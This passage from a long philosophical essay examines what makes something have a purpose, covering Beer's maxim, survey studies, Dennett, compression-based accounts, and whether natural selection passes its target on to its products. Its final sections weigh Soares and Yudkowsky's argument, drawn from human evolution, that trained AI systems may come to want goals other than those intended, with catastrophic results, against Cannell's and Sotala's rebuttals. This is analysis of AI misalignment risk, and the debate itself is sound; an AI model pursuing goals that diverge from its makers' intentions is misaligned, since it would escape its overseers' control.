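| Artifacts | 2.48 | 2.33 |
| Institutions | 2.03 | 3.12 |
| Human lives | 1.87 | 2.42 |
| Sacred objects | 3.20 | 1.02 |
| Animals | 1.46 | 1.66 |
| Body parts | 2.09 | 1.22 |

For institutions, the study varied what people currently use them for, not what they happen to cause. What the company does now mattered more than why anyone founded it, which seems to favour Beer. But Joel and Tamara decided what the company would sell, so the result doesn't show whether participants would treat an unwanted effect, such as tooth decay, as the company's purpose.

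The second study varied whether a thing was good at what people used it for, and whether that use was morally good. The rocket pops contained either something like vitamin C or an addictive substance with effects similar to cocaine's. Morality made very little difference. Effectiveness raised agreement by about one point on average, and by 1.13 points for institutions. So people are somewhat less willing to say that an institution is for something it does badly. This gives the negative half of Beer's maxim a little support, but the maxim would lead us to expect a much larger change.

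The third study varied who founded the company and who later ran it. When the owners founded it and later hired managers, the original design raised agreement by 2.99 points and the present use by only 1.34. When the owners hired another firm to set up the company and later took control, the figures were 0.93 and 3.52. Participants seem to have cared mainly about what the owners wanted, whether the owners were in charge at the founding or later. Prinzing and colleagues suggest that people treat owners as having authority over an institution's purpose. For ordinary artifacts, the effects were much the same whoever did the designing and using.

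This fits Alexander's claim that "purpose" usually means something like "goal", but adds that some people's goals count for more than others'. It also partly answers Reddy's question about whose goals matter, at least for a small company with two owners. It is less helpful for the Civil Service, which has no owner in that sense. The participants were adults in the United States, and Prinzing and colleagues acknowledge that owners may matter less in other cultures.

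A survey is good evidence about what people mean by a word, but it can't show why an institution exists. The participants knew only what was in the stories. Even if most of them agreed that a rain ceremony is for bringing rain, the ceremony could still survive because it prevents quarrels. The results may not support a single meaning, either. When design and use conflicted in the first study, many people gave ratings near one end of the scale or the other, and few chose the middle. The researchers suggest that people may have more than one concept of purpose or be unsure who has authority over the thing.

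### Explaining, evaluating and blaming

People use Beer's maxim to explain why an institution exists, to decide whether it is any good, and to hold someone responsible for the harm it does. Much of the trouble with the maxim comes from using it for all three.

What keeps the institution going matters most for explaining it. This may be an intention, as when officials protect a rule that suits them, or a benefit that nobody has noticed. Its other effects don't explain it, however large they are. The founders' intentions may explain why it began without explaining why it has lasted a century.

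To evaluate a system, we need to consider all its important effects, including the ones nobody wanted. Carbon dioxide from a bus does the same damage as carbon dioxide from a department that exists to emit it. We also need to compare the results with what would have happened without the system. Alexander imagines an Affordable Housing Bureau in a country where house prices keep rising. The bureau may still make housing slightly cheaper than it would otherwise be, while other laws and people push prices up. In that case, a critic who looked only at the rising prices would close an institution that was helping. Good intentions don't make the bureau any better at its job, although they may make its staff more willing to change when something isn't working.

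Responsibility depends on intention too, but also on which effects people could have foreseen and prevented. In *The Culpabliss Error*, Beer (1996) coins the word "culpabliss" for culpable ignorance of consequences. One of his examples is the packaging of his diabetes pills. To improve hygiene, experts replaced the bottle with a blister pack backed by heavy foil. Diabetes often makes people's fingers clumsy, so Beer frequently had to pick his pill up off the floor. Nobody intended this, and dropping pills was not the pack's purpose, but its designers should have known that people with diabetes would be opening it.

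In a grimmer example, Beer claims that young men who go to prison for fairly small offences in parts of the United States are certain to be raped by other prisoners, and that everyone who works in the field knows it. "Certain" is surely too strong, but his argument holds if the risk is serious and well known. A judge who ordered rape as a punishment would cause an outcry, yet judges pass sentences that expose people to it. The assaults probably don't help to explain why prisons exist, but they do count against the prisons, and officials who know about the risk and could reduce it are partly to blame.

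It also matters whether people keep running a system after they learn what it does. One of Alexander's readers recalled a joke about a man who gets a new outdoor cat from the shelter each time coyotes eat his last one. His neighbour remarks that he seems to be feeding shelter cats to coyotes. The man goes to the shelter because he wants a pet, but after the third or fourth cat, that no longer excuses him.

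Beer reaches his essay's conclusions about blame without mentioning his maxim. The managers of the accident-prone company are in the same position as the man with the cats. Their workers can agree that the safety policy is for preventing accidents and still hold the managers responsible for leaving it unchanged when it fails.

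## The view that there is no deeper fact about purpose

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that sometimes nothing settles what an artifact is for. On his view, we describe things as having purposes because this helps us understand and predict them, and when two such descriptions work equally well, there is no further fact about which is correct. People who disagree about whether an artifact's purpose lies in its maker's plan, its history or its effects usually assume, by contrast, that one of these must settle the matter.

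Dennett set out the case for this view in a chapter of his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*. The title is his name for explaining what something does by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. Much of the chapter is about meaning, or what philosophers call intentionality, which is the sense in which a map is about a city or a belief can be about a horse. He treats meaning and purpose together because a map or a belief can be wrong only if there is something it is supposed to get right.

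### A vending machine in Panama

Dennett begins with a drinks machine built to accept US quarters. Inserting a quarter puts the machine into an internal state he calls Q. A worthless metal disc of the right size and weight does the same. No physical fact about the two events makes the second one a mistake. It is a mistake only because the machine's designers, owners and users want it to detect quarters.

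Suppose the machine then goes to Panama. American mints struck the Panamanian quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, so ordinary vending machines can't tell the coins apart. The machine works as before, but now a balboa is the right coin and a US quarter is a slug. Dennett imagines that it has a counter, which stood at 1,435,792 when it left the United States. When the machine counts its first balboa, is that an error by a quarter-detector or a success by a balboa-detector?

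His answer follows Ruth Millikan's theory that functions come from selection. If the local Pepsi franchise-holder chose the machine because it can detect balboas, it is a balboa-detector from the first coin. If it arrived by mistake, the first coin means nothing in particular, and the machine gets its new function once somebody notices it is useful and starts using it.

Hardly anyone objects to the view that there is no deeper fact about a vending machine's purpose, because the machine has only *derived* purposes, which come from the purposes of something else. But most people believe that their own purposes are *original*, meaning that they don't come from the purposes of anything else.

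### The robot and the sleeper

Dennett's second example is meant to undermine that belief. Suppose you want to see the 25th century, and a capsule can keep you alive but unconscious until 2401. The capsule will need power and protection for four hundred years. You could build a fixed installation on a good site, but somebody might later build a motorway through it. So you build a giant robot to carry the capsule, find energy and move away from danger.

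You will be asleep, so the robot has to make its own plans. Other people's robots may be competing for the same energy, so you also give it the ability to form alliances. But another robot might persuade yours to abandon its mission for another, and yours could then spend a century working against you.

People who think artifacts have only derived purposes must say that the robot never really decides or wants anything, however well it plans. Dennett points out that biologists already describe us in much the same way. In 1976 Richard Dawkins described living things as survival machines for their genes. Genes can't foresee danger or plan, so they depend on the bodies they help to build, as the sleeper depends on the robot. If the robot's purposes are merely derived because it owes its design to something else, then ours are merely derived too, from genes that intend nothing. If our purposes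 are real despite their origin, it is hard to see why the robot's couldn't be.

The sleeper wanted something, whereas natural selection has no foresight and doesn't represent anything, so perhaps our purposes had nothing to derive from. Dennett accepts this difference but says that selection can still favour a thing for one reason rather than another, as it favoured hearts for circulating blood and not for their rhythm. He also thinks that an explanation of minds should end in something mindless.

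That account of where purposes come from is reasonable, but it doesn't show that we still have the purposes of whatever produced us. Dennett himself says that people can learn to ignore their genes' interests and choose other goals. Suppose the robot changes sides and builds a ramp so that its new ally can reach a solar farm. The robot exists because somebody wanted to protect a sleeper, but that doesn't help explain the ramp's slope.

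### When more than one interpretation fits

When a frog snaps at a lead pellet, we can say either that its eye wrongly signalled a fly, or that its eye correctly signalled a small dark moving thing and the mistake came later, in the brain. In the ponds where frogs evolved, an eye that did one of these jobs usually did the other as well. Dennett holds that when the evidence supports both interpretations, there is no fact about which is right. Many philosophers regard this indeterminacy as a serious problem for evolutionary theories of meaning, and *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists several attempts to solve it. Dennett thinks we should expect it, because organs evolve without any specification of what they are for.

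Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, applies this view to tools and machines, and calls the inventor "just another user". Someone who sets out to invent an alarm clock may succeed only in making a paperweight. Her intention is a historical fact, but it doesn't establish what the object is for. Current users aren't the final authority either, since they can be wrong about what an object does well and may later use it for something else.

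He thinks some interpretations are better than others. In 1900 divers found the Antikythera mechanism, an elaborate set of bronze gears, in an ancient Greek shipwreck. Nobody could ask its makers what it was for, but it was almost certainly a model of the planets, because calculations from its gears show that it would have been an accurate one by the astronomy of the time. Similarly, if a tool would be bad at removing cherry stones, that counts against its being a cherry-pitter. By this standard, the contraceptive pill isn't for giving its users more children, because it would be very bad at that.

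An artifact's purpose can't be just anything it does well. A laptop makes a good paperweight, but interpreting it as one leaves the keyboard and screen unexplained. Dennett's method therefore needs some measure of how much of an artifact an interpretation explains.

### Searle, Fodor and Dretske

John Searle, Dennett's best-known opponent, agrees with him about purpose in much of the natural world. Kroes (2003), in *Screwdriver Philosophy*, quotes Searle's claim that functions are "always observer relative", which he applies to natural objects as well as artifacts. On this view, a heart is for pumping blood only relative to people who see it that way.

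Searle disagrees about minds. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he holds that minds have intrinsic content and that a program, being purely formal, can't guarantee any. A sentence's meaning depends on the minds of the people who use it, but a thought doesn't need anyone else to give it meaning. So a screwdriver is for turning screws because people assign it that function, and there is no need to trace the assignment back to their genes.

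Searle's view matches how thinking feels. If you want a glass of water, it is odd to be told that this is a matter of interpretation. Dennett replies with a story about a baseball game he umpired, in which he signalled "out" with his thumb while shouting "safe". When the players asked which he had meant, he couldn't tell. He decided the shout should count because he was better at talking than at hand signals, but anyone else could have reached the same verdict. The story shows that people don't always know what they mean. It is weaker evidence that they never have definite purposes, since an umpire's signal and call usually match.

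Jerry Fodor thought that the vending machine was irrelevant to minds, and he wanted to explain error without appealing to evolution. To do so, he had to solve what *Covariance II* calls the disjunction problem. Suppose a thought means whatever causes it, and a cow on a dark night sometimes makes you think "horse". Then the thought seems to mean "horse or cow on a dark night", so you weren't wrong. Fodor's solution was that thinking "horse" is a mistake here because cows cause the thought only because horses do, whereas horses would cause it even if cows didn't. Dennett objects that the thought could still mean "horse, or some other animal that looks like one". To rule that out, we have to say what the thought is supposed to pick out, which is what Fodor was trying to explain.

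Fred Dretske looked for functions that nobody assigns. When a short circuit rings a doorbell, the ringing falsely signals that someone is at the door, but only because we gave the bell that function. Feser (2010) explains that for Dretske, natural functions most plausibly arise from biological needs. For instance, some marine bacteria have an internal magnetic sensor that keeps them away from surface water that is toxic to them.

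Dretske based his account of beliefs on learning. An animal that learns by trial and error can give its internal states functions that no designer chose. He accepted that Dennett's robot would therefore have no original purposes when it left the workshop, but might acquire some from experience. This puts his view much closer to Dennett's than to the view that artifacts can never have purposes of their own.

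Fodor complained that nothing marks the end of learning, so it is arbitrary to say when a state's function becomes fixed and errors become possible. Dennett added that selection, like learning, is a kind of trial and error, so if learning can give a state a function during one lifetime, selection should be able to do it over many. Dennett's point is a good reply to anyone who thinks learning can give a state a function but selection can't. It doesn't answer Searle, whose view relies on neither.

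### Whether selection is enough like a designer

The robot argument works only if natural selection does for us roughly what the engineer does for the robot. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, gives two reasons to doubt that it does.

The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that selection explains why a trait is common, but not why a particular animal has it. Suppose an animal has two offspring, and only one has a useful new trait. The one without it dies, and the other passes the trait to a daughter. The daughter has the trait because of mutation and inheritance, and she would have had it even if her uncle had lived. Sober's argument is controversial, and Nanay allows that it might be enough for Dennett if selection explained why minds like ours are common.

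Nanay's other objection is that Dennett has to say what makes your heart the same type of thing as your ancestors' hearts. When a factory designs a corkscrew to open bottles, that explains what each corkscrew of that type is for. But selection acted on your ancestors' hearts, not on yours, so it explains what your heart is for only if the two are the same type. Hearts can't be grouped by shape, because fish hearts differ from ours and a malformed heart is still a heart. They can't be grouped by inherited genes either, because that would also group an eagle's wing with an ancient amphibian's foreleg. And if a heart is whatever has the function of pumping blood, the explanation of function is circular.

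Dennett could probably avoid the circle by leaving out types and relying, as Millikan does, on the copying of the genes that build hearts. He could then say what selection favoured without first sorting things into hearts and other things. For the eagle, we look at what has recently kept the genes for its forelimbs being copied, which is flight. "Recently" is vague, so there may be no exact moment when a foreleg became a wing, but Dennett never thought there was one.

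In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett (1993) doubts that we need evolution to identify mistakes. He imagines an animal that snaps at flies and sometimes gets a bit of bark that the wind has blown past. It may want flies, or it may want anything small and dark. If it catches flies in several other ways and ignores every other chance to eat bark, then it wants flies, and the bark was a mistake. We can learn this by watching the animal, without knowing anything about its ancestors. Bennett thinks a vending machine is a bad model for a mind because it does too little for this method to work.

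Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, answered that he had chosen a very simple machine so that nobody would be tempted to look for a deep fact about its errors. The challenge was then to say what a more complicated case adds. Bennett answers that it adds behaviour, which rules out many of the rival interpretations. This seems right, but Bennett agrees with Dennett that if no evidence settles which of two things an animal believes, neither answer is the correct one.

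### Purpose as compression

A more recent proposal is to measure how well a purpose fits a thing. *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose* (2024), by Ramana Kumar, Steve Petersen and John Wentworth, starts from Kumar's question of what about a heart or a hammer *itself* gives it a function, regardless of where it came from.

Petersen imagines spending decades collecting pieces of driftwood that fit together into an almost solid sphere. Are they supposed to fit together? Wentworth answers that the pieces have no such purpose while they are scattered around the world, but the pile does. His reason is that the shortest program that generates a description of a thing sometimes has this form:

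argmax_x objective(x), subject to constraints(x)

"Argmax" means the option that scores highest. If a program like this needs far fewer bits than any other kind of program, the thing is well modelled as having been optimised for that objective. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

In a small version with invented numbers, suppose a catalogue already gives the shape of each of the world's roughly one billion pieces of driftwood, and we want to record where the ten pieces are. The world's shoreline is about a billion metres long, so locating one piece to the nearest metre takes 30 bits, because 2³⁰ is about a billion.

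- *Listing the positions.* Ten pieces at 30 bits each take 300 bits.
- *Using an objective.* Suppose it takes 100 bits to say "find the ten pieces in the catalogue that fill a sphere with the least empty space". Saying where the pile is takes another 30, which makes 130 bits.

The objective saves 170 bits. Noting that the pieces are in a pile would save nothing, because we would still have to say which ten they are, and picking each out of a billion takes 30 bits.

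Petersen considers a case where the pieces are scattered along one kilometre of beach instead of gathered in a pile. It takes 20 bits to say which kilometre, and 10 bits to locate each of the ten pieces within it. The total is 100 + 20 + (10 × 10) = 220 bits, so the saving falls to 80. If the pieces are spread over about 520 kilometres, the total is 301 bits and there is no saving. The purpose fades gradually as the pieces spread out, with no particular distance at which it disappears.

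Most real artifacts aren't the best possible of their kind. For these, Wentworth suggests that the program should choose from the better options instead of taking the best one. This saves fewer bits, because we still have to specify which of those options the artifact is.

His own example of something that probably compresses in this way is a neural network that has learned to play Go. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are a huge list of numbers. If you know how large the network is and that somebody trained it to win at Go, you know a good deal about the weights, though the remaining information in them will still look random.

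### Why background knowledge matters

The 100-bit instruction is short only for someone who already knows what a sphere is. If another observer needed 300 bits to explain the same objective, her total would be 330 bits, and listing the positions would take fewer.

Knowing more can also remove a purpose. If we already know that a wooden ball broke up on this beach, we would expect to find ten pieces there that fit together. Adding that somebody chose them for their fit would not simplify our account of them.

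Petersen worries that the description of any rock compresses very well if you know the laws of physics and the conditions in which the rock formed. Physicists can write many of those laws as an optimisation that minimises a quantity called action, so a careless version of the proposal would give every falling stone a purpose. Wentworth therefore counts only how much a further objective shortens the description once we have used what we already know. By the same test, "the best paperweight" barely shortens a description of a laptop's keyboard, while "a portable machine for writing and calculating" shortens it a lot.

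Purpose then depends partly on what the observer knows and the language in which she writes her programs, but not on what she would like to be true. Once we fix her knowledge and language, whether an objective shortens her description is a mathematical question.

### An accidental heart

Philosophers often test theories of function on Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person that forms by chance in a swamp. His heart pumps blood, but he has no ancestors. Theories that require a history of selection therefore imply that his heart isn't for anything. Kumar thinks this misses the point of asking about functions.

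The compression proposal gives Swampman's heart the same function as yours, because its valves and chambers are in the same places and calling it "a good pump for blood, made of living tissue" shortens its description by the same amount. A heart can be well modelled as the result of optimisation even if nothing in its history optimised it, just as the tide could by a fluke wash up the perfect pile of driftwood.

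Whether this is an advantage depends on the question. The heart's origin hardly matters if we want to know what it does for Swampman or how to repair it. But "for pumping blood" is a false answer to why there is a heart in the swamp, and the historical theories correctly exclude it.

### A net with two goals

Suppose that in one village, every extra fish a family catches improves its children's chances of survival. Describing one of the village's nets knot by knot takes 2,000 bits. Describing it as "the net that catches the most fish, given this much twine and time" takes 300 bits. Describing it as "the net that leaves its maker the most surviving children, given this much twine and time" also takes 300 bits, at least for a biologist who thinks about survival every day. Both objectives pick out the same net, and each shortens the description by 1,700 bits.

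The design goal and the fitness goal are then tied. Kumar and Petersen each suggest that when several programs are about the same length, the choice between them is truly ambiguous. Dennett reached the same conclusion, but their version adds a measure of how close the rivals are.

For the contraceptive pill, one candidate purpose gives a better description than the other. The goal "prevent pregnancy with as few side effects as possible" helps to describe the pill. The goal "leave the user as many descendants as possible" would lead us to expect something more like a fertility drug, so we would still have to describe the pill from scratch.

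More evidence could also break the tie over the net. If the village starts buying its food, catching fish will no longer affect anyone's survival. If people still keep making the nets that catch the most fish, the fishing goal will describe the whole series of nets better. Bennett used the same method on flies and bark.

Beaver dams are a harder case because we already have some of that evidence. Since beavers respond to the sound of the stream, "build where you hear running water" predicts their behaviour better than "deepen the pond" does. But deepening the pond probably explains why beavers react to the sound. Another experiment on beavers wouldn't settle which of these the dam is *really* for, and here Dennett seems right that there is nothing left to find out.

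### Whether this recovers "supposed to"

Near the end of the dialogue, Petersen wonders whether compression captures what he originally wanted. Saying that a heart is well modelled as a product of optimisation for pumping is different from saying that it is *supposed* to pump.

The proposal allows for some malfunctions. If a hair dryer's motor burns out, "a device for blowing warm air, with a burnt-out motor" is still much shorter than a list of all its parts and their positions, so the dryer keeps its function and we can say what has gone wrong. But this works only because the rest of the dryer is so well suited to blowing air. The worse a thing is at its job, the less the job helps us to describe it. Someone's first attempt at a flying machine might be so badly designed that "for flying" doesn't shorten its description at all. The proposal then gives it no function, though its maker would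 call it a failed aircraft. Amulets against the evil eye also get no function, since no arrangement of beads works better than another.

Even where the proposal finds an objective, it doesn't explain why falling short of it is a fault. Kumar suggests that things that work for something we care about are supposed to keep working. That may be true, but then the "supposed to" comes from what we care about, not from the compression. Wentworth warns against reading a moral "should" into any of this. The spike protein of the COVID-19 virus presumably has the function of getting into cells, but we don't think it ought to succeed.

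Dennett would probably say that there is no deeper fact about purpose to recover. Calling some of a vending machine's responses errors is useful because it helps engineers build a better machine, and he doesn't think the word needs any further justification. This account is nearly enough for artifacts. The owner of a burnt-out hair dryer can fairly complain that it is supposed to work because she paid for something that would dry her hair, a fact that isn't in the shortest description of the wiring.

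## Whether a selecting process passes its target on to its products

People who disagree about what purposes are can still ask whether natural selection, a maker and the thing she makes all share one target. Beavers are one case where they may not. Selection favoured dam-builders because ponds protected them, but the beaver itself seems to want to quiet the sound of running water. People's goals can differ much more from what selection favoured. Some writers on AI treat this difference as important evidence about what any powerful selecting process will produce, while others think we can learn almost nothing from it.

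### Three targets and a sweetener

Sucralose is an artificial sweetener that tastes sweet but provides no energy. A can of diet drink made with it involves three separate targets:

- *The selection criterion.* Gene variants spread when their carriers left more surviving descendants than other people did.
- *The agent's goal.* The drinker wants something sweet.
- *The design goal.* The manufacturer set out to make a drink that tastes sweet and has no calories.

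The drinker's goal is connected to the criterion because foragers found sweetness mostly in fruit and honey, which gave them energy. Suppose half of a foraging population has an allele for a strong liking for sweet food. Carriers raise 2.2 children each and the others raise 2.0, and again each child has one parent. The mean is 2.1, so the allele's share rises from 0.5 to 1.1 / 2.1, or about 0.52. Now suppose their descendants live in a town where everyone has enough to eat and much of the sweetness comes from sucralose. If both groups raise 2.0 children each, the allele's share does not change. People like sweet things as much as before and the criterion is the same, but the liking no longer affects how many children they raise.

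*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* objects to the common claim that sucralose defeats evolution because it has no calories. If evolution had a target, the review argues, it was reproduction rather than calories. In a rich country, too much sugar makes people obese, which is bad for their fertility, so sucralose might bring them closer to that target.

The objection is right that calories were only one way of meeting the criterion. But that doesn't make the criterion the drinker's goal. She wanted a sweet drink, or perhaps to lose weight, and whether that benefits her genes depends on how much food is in the shops. The sweetener is therefore a weak test of whether she has the criterion as a goal. A better test would be a case where what she likes clearly conflicts with what spreads her genes.

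### Executing adaptations

In an influential explanation of the gap between the criterion and the goal, the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argue that we should think of an organism as executing adaptations, not as maximising its fitness. If people whose tongues respond strongly to sugar eat more fruit and leave more descendants, those descendants inherit the response to sugar but not the reason it spread. So the response persists in a town full of diet drinks, where that reason no longer applies.

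Tooby and Cosmides go further and suggest that a goal such as "have as many offspring as possible" is probably impossible to build into any computational system. It would be hard because an animal choosing between two berries can taste at once which is sweeter, but gets no signal about which will lead to more great-grandchildren. For people, "impossible" seems too strong, since anyone who has read a biology textbook could now decide to spread her genes and plan accordingly. But nobody could have had that goal in those terms until very recently. A character in *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, points out that no one had heard of DNA before the 19th or 20th century.

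One objection is that Tooby and Cosmides confuse how an organism acts with why it acts. The chess computer Deep Blue only executed instructions, but it pursued good positions by executing them. Similarly, an organism might maximise its expected fitness by executing adaptations, and make mistakes in a modern town only because its expectations are out of date.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. Deep Blue scored each position it considered and chose its moves accordingly, so in a strange position it would still look for a high score. Nothing in a beaver calculates its expected number of descendants, though biologists often find it useful to say that the beaver behaves *as if* it made this calculation. But a woman may know exactly what contraception does and use it all her life because she doesn't want children. Her expectations are accurate. If she still counts as maximising her expected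 fitness, then so does everyone, whatever they do, and the theory can't predict what people will do.

We also don't need to add a hidden wish for descendants to motives that already explain what people do. Selection explains why a kick in the testicles hurts, and the pain is enough to explain why men avoid it. Similarly, a father who sits up all night with a sick child is helping to pass on his genes, but this doesn't make his love for the child a disguised interest in genes.

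### Soares and Yudkowsky's argument

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky build on this idea in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill us all. Their argument from human evolution goes roughly like this:

1. Natural selection kept or dropped our ancestors' genes according to how well they reproduced.
2. It produced people who want things that used to go along with reproducing, such as tasty food, sex and status.
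3. When people invented new ways to get these things without reproducing, they used them.
4. So a process that selects very hard for one result can produce capable agents who want something else.

Soares and Yudkowsky expect training to do the same to AI systems, and conclude that what a system ends up wanting is not reliably related to what its makers train it for.

Their best-known example is food. SuperSummary's guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that selection for eating energy-rich food gave us taste buds that favour sugar, fat and salt. Bear fat with honey and salt would supply more energy than ice cream, but people often prefer the ice cream, even when it is frozen. In an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares adds Oreos and Doritos as examples. Our ancestors ate well by eating what they enjoyed, but the small difference between enjoying food and eating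 well grew large once people could manufacture whatever they enjoyed.

Plenty of people want children, so one could object that selection can't have failed completely. *A lot of people want kids*, in the book's online supplement, addresses this objection. But people compete much harder for promotions and places at top universities than for chances to donate to sperm or egg banks, which have to pay their donors. Most tyrants didn't use their power to have thousands of children.

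The sperm bank is much better evidence than the sweetener, and better than most uses of contraception, since a couple who use condoms may only be postponing a birth. A man who donates sperm gives up very little and may gain several children whom other people will raise. If men wanted copies of their genes, we would expect them to pay to donate.

Soares and Yudkowsky also imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with other molecular machinery. It prevents every illness, lengthens healthy life and doesn't change anyone's personality. They expect that parents would be delighted for their children to have it, once it was cheap and they trusted it. If so, parents care about their children and not about the DNA in them. The treatment doesn't exist, so this is a guess, but quite a plausible one. Some couples go through years of fertility treatment before they consider adopting,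 but that doesn't necessarily show that they care about DNA itself. They may want a pregnancy, or a child who takes after them, and replacing the child's DNA wouldn't change that resemblance.

Soares and Yudkowsky accept that a few people may really care about their genes. They suspect that others who try to have as many children as possible enjoy the competition, and would compete just as hard if children had no DNA.

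*Have we really forsaken natural selection?* suggests that selection in the broadest sense favours anything that tends to exist, not genes in particular. By that standard, families who gave up their DNA and flourished for a million years would be a triumph of natural selection. But anything that lasts meets the standard, whatever its goals, so we can't tell from people's survival whether they took on a target from the process that made them.

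### Whether human numbers show success

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), by Jacob Cannell, argues that human evolution is an example of alignment succeeding, where Soares sees it failing. "Alignment" is AI researchers' word for getting a system to act on the goals its makers intend. In a passage that *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* contrasts with Cannell's essay, Soares objects that people never started eating or having sex because they had worked out that it would spread their genes, and that they invented condoms. Cannell compares this to an engineer criticising one detail of a design while ignoring its score. If evolution scores a species by the number of copies of its genes, humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape species.

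On this view, it doesn't matter that many individuals fail to reproduce, or that hardly anyone thinks about genes. Hunger, desire and love of children work together, and if one fails in some people, the others usually make up for it. Cannell also thinks that some people consciously pursue something like fitness, and mentions the old nobility's concern with bloodlines. If the other motives had started to fail too often, the genes of such people would have become more common.

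Contraception isn't the sudden disaster that some versions of Soares's argument suggest, either. Cannell says people had something like condoms at least 5,000 years ago and that various ancient civilisations understood contraception, but the population grew anyway.

A commenter on Cannell's essay put the world fertility rate at 2.3 children per woman, above the roughly 2.1 that keeps a population stable. The commenter gave no source, so the figure is only rough. If it is right, each generation is 2.3 / 2.1 ≈ 1.1 times the size of the last, although many developed countries are below 2.1. This supports Cannell's claim that contraception hasn't ruined the species so far. Soares and Yudkowsky point to falling birth rates, which bear on their claim that people use new technology to get what they like even when they leave fewer descendants.

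Neither the fertility rate nor its fall shows what people are aiming for. A rate of six children per woman could result from a love of children, a lack of contraception or a need for help on the farm, even if no one cared about passing on their genes.

Cattle are another example. When another reader asked what counts as success in evolutionary terms, one answer was a population's total body mass, a measure on which only cattle surpass humans. Cattle have so much total mass because people breed them for food. It would be strange to infer from this that cattle have taken on the goal of producing as many cattle as possible.

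### A gene that wins while its species loses

Cannell's critics also object that natural selection doesn't increase the total number of anything. It favours genes that become more common *relative to their rivals*, which a gene can do without increasing in number. One critic describes a gene, A, that helps its carriers reproduce slightly more than everyone else, while each copy makes the whole species reproduce slightly less.

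Let p be the share of the population that carries A. In an invented example, carriers each leave 1.2 − 0.4p surviving offspring and non-carriers each leave 1.1 − 0.4p, again with one parent per child.

- If nobody carries A, each individual leaves 1.1 offspring, and the population grows by 10% per generation.
- If half carry it, carriers leave 1.0 and the others 0.9. The population shrinks by 5%, but the share of A rises from 0.5 to 0.5 / 0.95, or about 0.53.
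- If everybody carries it, each individual leaves 0.8. After ten more generations, only about 11% of the population remains.

Carriers of gene A do better than non-carriers at every stage, so A takes over even though the species is heading for extinction. A gene with the opposite effects would disappear, although it would have made the species more numerous. If relative frequency is the criterion, people clearly don't maximise it, since they could often have more children than their neighbours and choose not to.

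Cannell answers that selection also works on larger units. A gene that ruins its own population tends to disappear along with it, and organisms have evolved defences against stretches of DNA that copy themselves at the body's expense. The critics accept that such selection happens but think it is far weaker than selection among genes within a species. They also accuse Cannell of taking an extreme result of a search and claiming afterwards that it was the search's target.

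Cannell's strongest answer is that the choice of measure hardly matters, because humans aren't a failure on any reasonable one. That is probably true if failure means extinction, which is what he has in mind, since he is arguing against people who think a mismatch between an AI system's goals and ours would kill everyone. He says that if such mismatches normally end in disaster, we should expect to find the remains of other clever species, such as intelligent dinosaurs, that died out soon after they developed technology, but we haven't found any.

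This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The lack of ruins suggests that no other species got that far, so we have only one case, and we could only be discussing it if our own species had survived. Cannell recognises this last problem, but still thinks that if other species had got that far and died out, we might have found their ruins.

He is more convincing about the outcome of selection than about people's goals. Selection for reproduction did lead to a lot of reproduction. But how people use sperm banks is better evidence of whether they adopted reproduction as a goal than the size of the population is.

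One of the readers adds that selection corrects its mistakes. Groups that have few children shrink, and the people who replace them may love having children more than they love sex. Another replies that culture changes much faster than genes, so groups with large families may stop having them before selection has had much effect. Even if selection did eventually fill the world with people who want children, those people might still be happy to accept the treatment that replaces DNA.

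### Whether there was ever a single target

Kaj Sotala questions whether selection targets fitness at all. In his view, selection favours particular traits, which vary with the circumstances, and fitness measures how strongly it favours them. Some bacteria, for example, make a toxin along with an antidote that protects them. Making both helps when their neighbours are vulnerable, but it wastes energy when the neighbours are immune, and selection then favours bacteria that make neither. Since selection can favour opposite traits at different times, Sotala thinks it is misleading to say that it was training the bacteria for one goal.

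The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* similarly points out that we say farmers breed cows for milk, not for fitness, even though the cows with the most milk are the ones that have calves. By the same standard, selection bred people for mating, hunting, finding allies and avoiding disease. People still want to do most of these things, so in this sense selection passed on its targets rather well.

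This is a good correction to the idea that evolution spent millions of years trying to teach people one lesson. But Soares and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't need that idea, only that a drive can spread because of one of its effects and continue after it stops having that effect. Sotala accepts this weaker claim but rejects the stronger one, that human history shows people departing far from what selection shaped them to want. Most people still want children and put considerable effort into having them, and the fall in birth rates is recent and may not last.

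Part of the dispute is about what counts as a swerve. For almost all of history nobody could eliminate a disease, and then within a very short time people wiped out smallpox. Selection can't have favoured this new behaviour directly. It came from old motives such as curiosity, fear of death and concern for others, which leave each person to work out what to do. Those who worry about sudden changes take this to show how quickly an old motive can produce something unrecognisable. Sotala thinks our distant ancestors would easily have recognised the achievement and would have cheered a story about heroes who destroyed a plague for ever.

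He seems right about smallpox, but a goal can stay recognisable while its effect on fitness changes completely. Our ancestors would also have understood why someone likes ice cream, or wants the pleasure of sex without having another child.

### What breeders get

Selective breeding is a useful comparison because breeders, unlike natural selection, have a goal in mind. The optimist in the dialogue points out that breeding basically works, since people who wanted loyal dogs and meaty livestock got them.

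The pessimist answers with cases where selection didn't produce what the selectors wanted. When farmers bred from the hens that laid the most eggs in each coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less. When experimenters selected insects for living in small populations, the insects ate one another's larvae instead of limiting their breeding.

In the hen house, all three targets are different. The farmer wanted more eggs from the coop, but selected hens by how many eggs each laid compared with the others. A hen could do well on that measure by bullying the others, so the next generation inherited aggression.

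The optimist accepts all this but blames the farmer for not thinking about what he was really selecting. She adds that aliens who studied our ancestors could have predicted that civilised people would care more about sex, sugar and fun than about gene frequencies. If she is right, a selecting process can fail to pass on its criterion and still produce goals that a careful observer could foresee. This is the weak point in Soares and Yudkowsky's argument, since human evolution is good evidence that an agent's goals can differ from the criterion that shaped it, but not that nobody could have predicted the difference.

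### Pope's objection to the comparison

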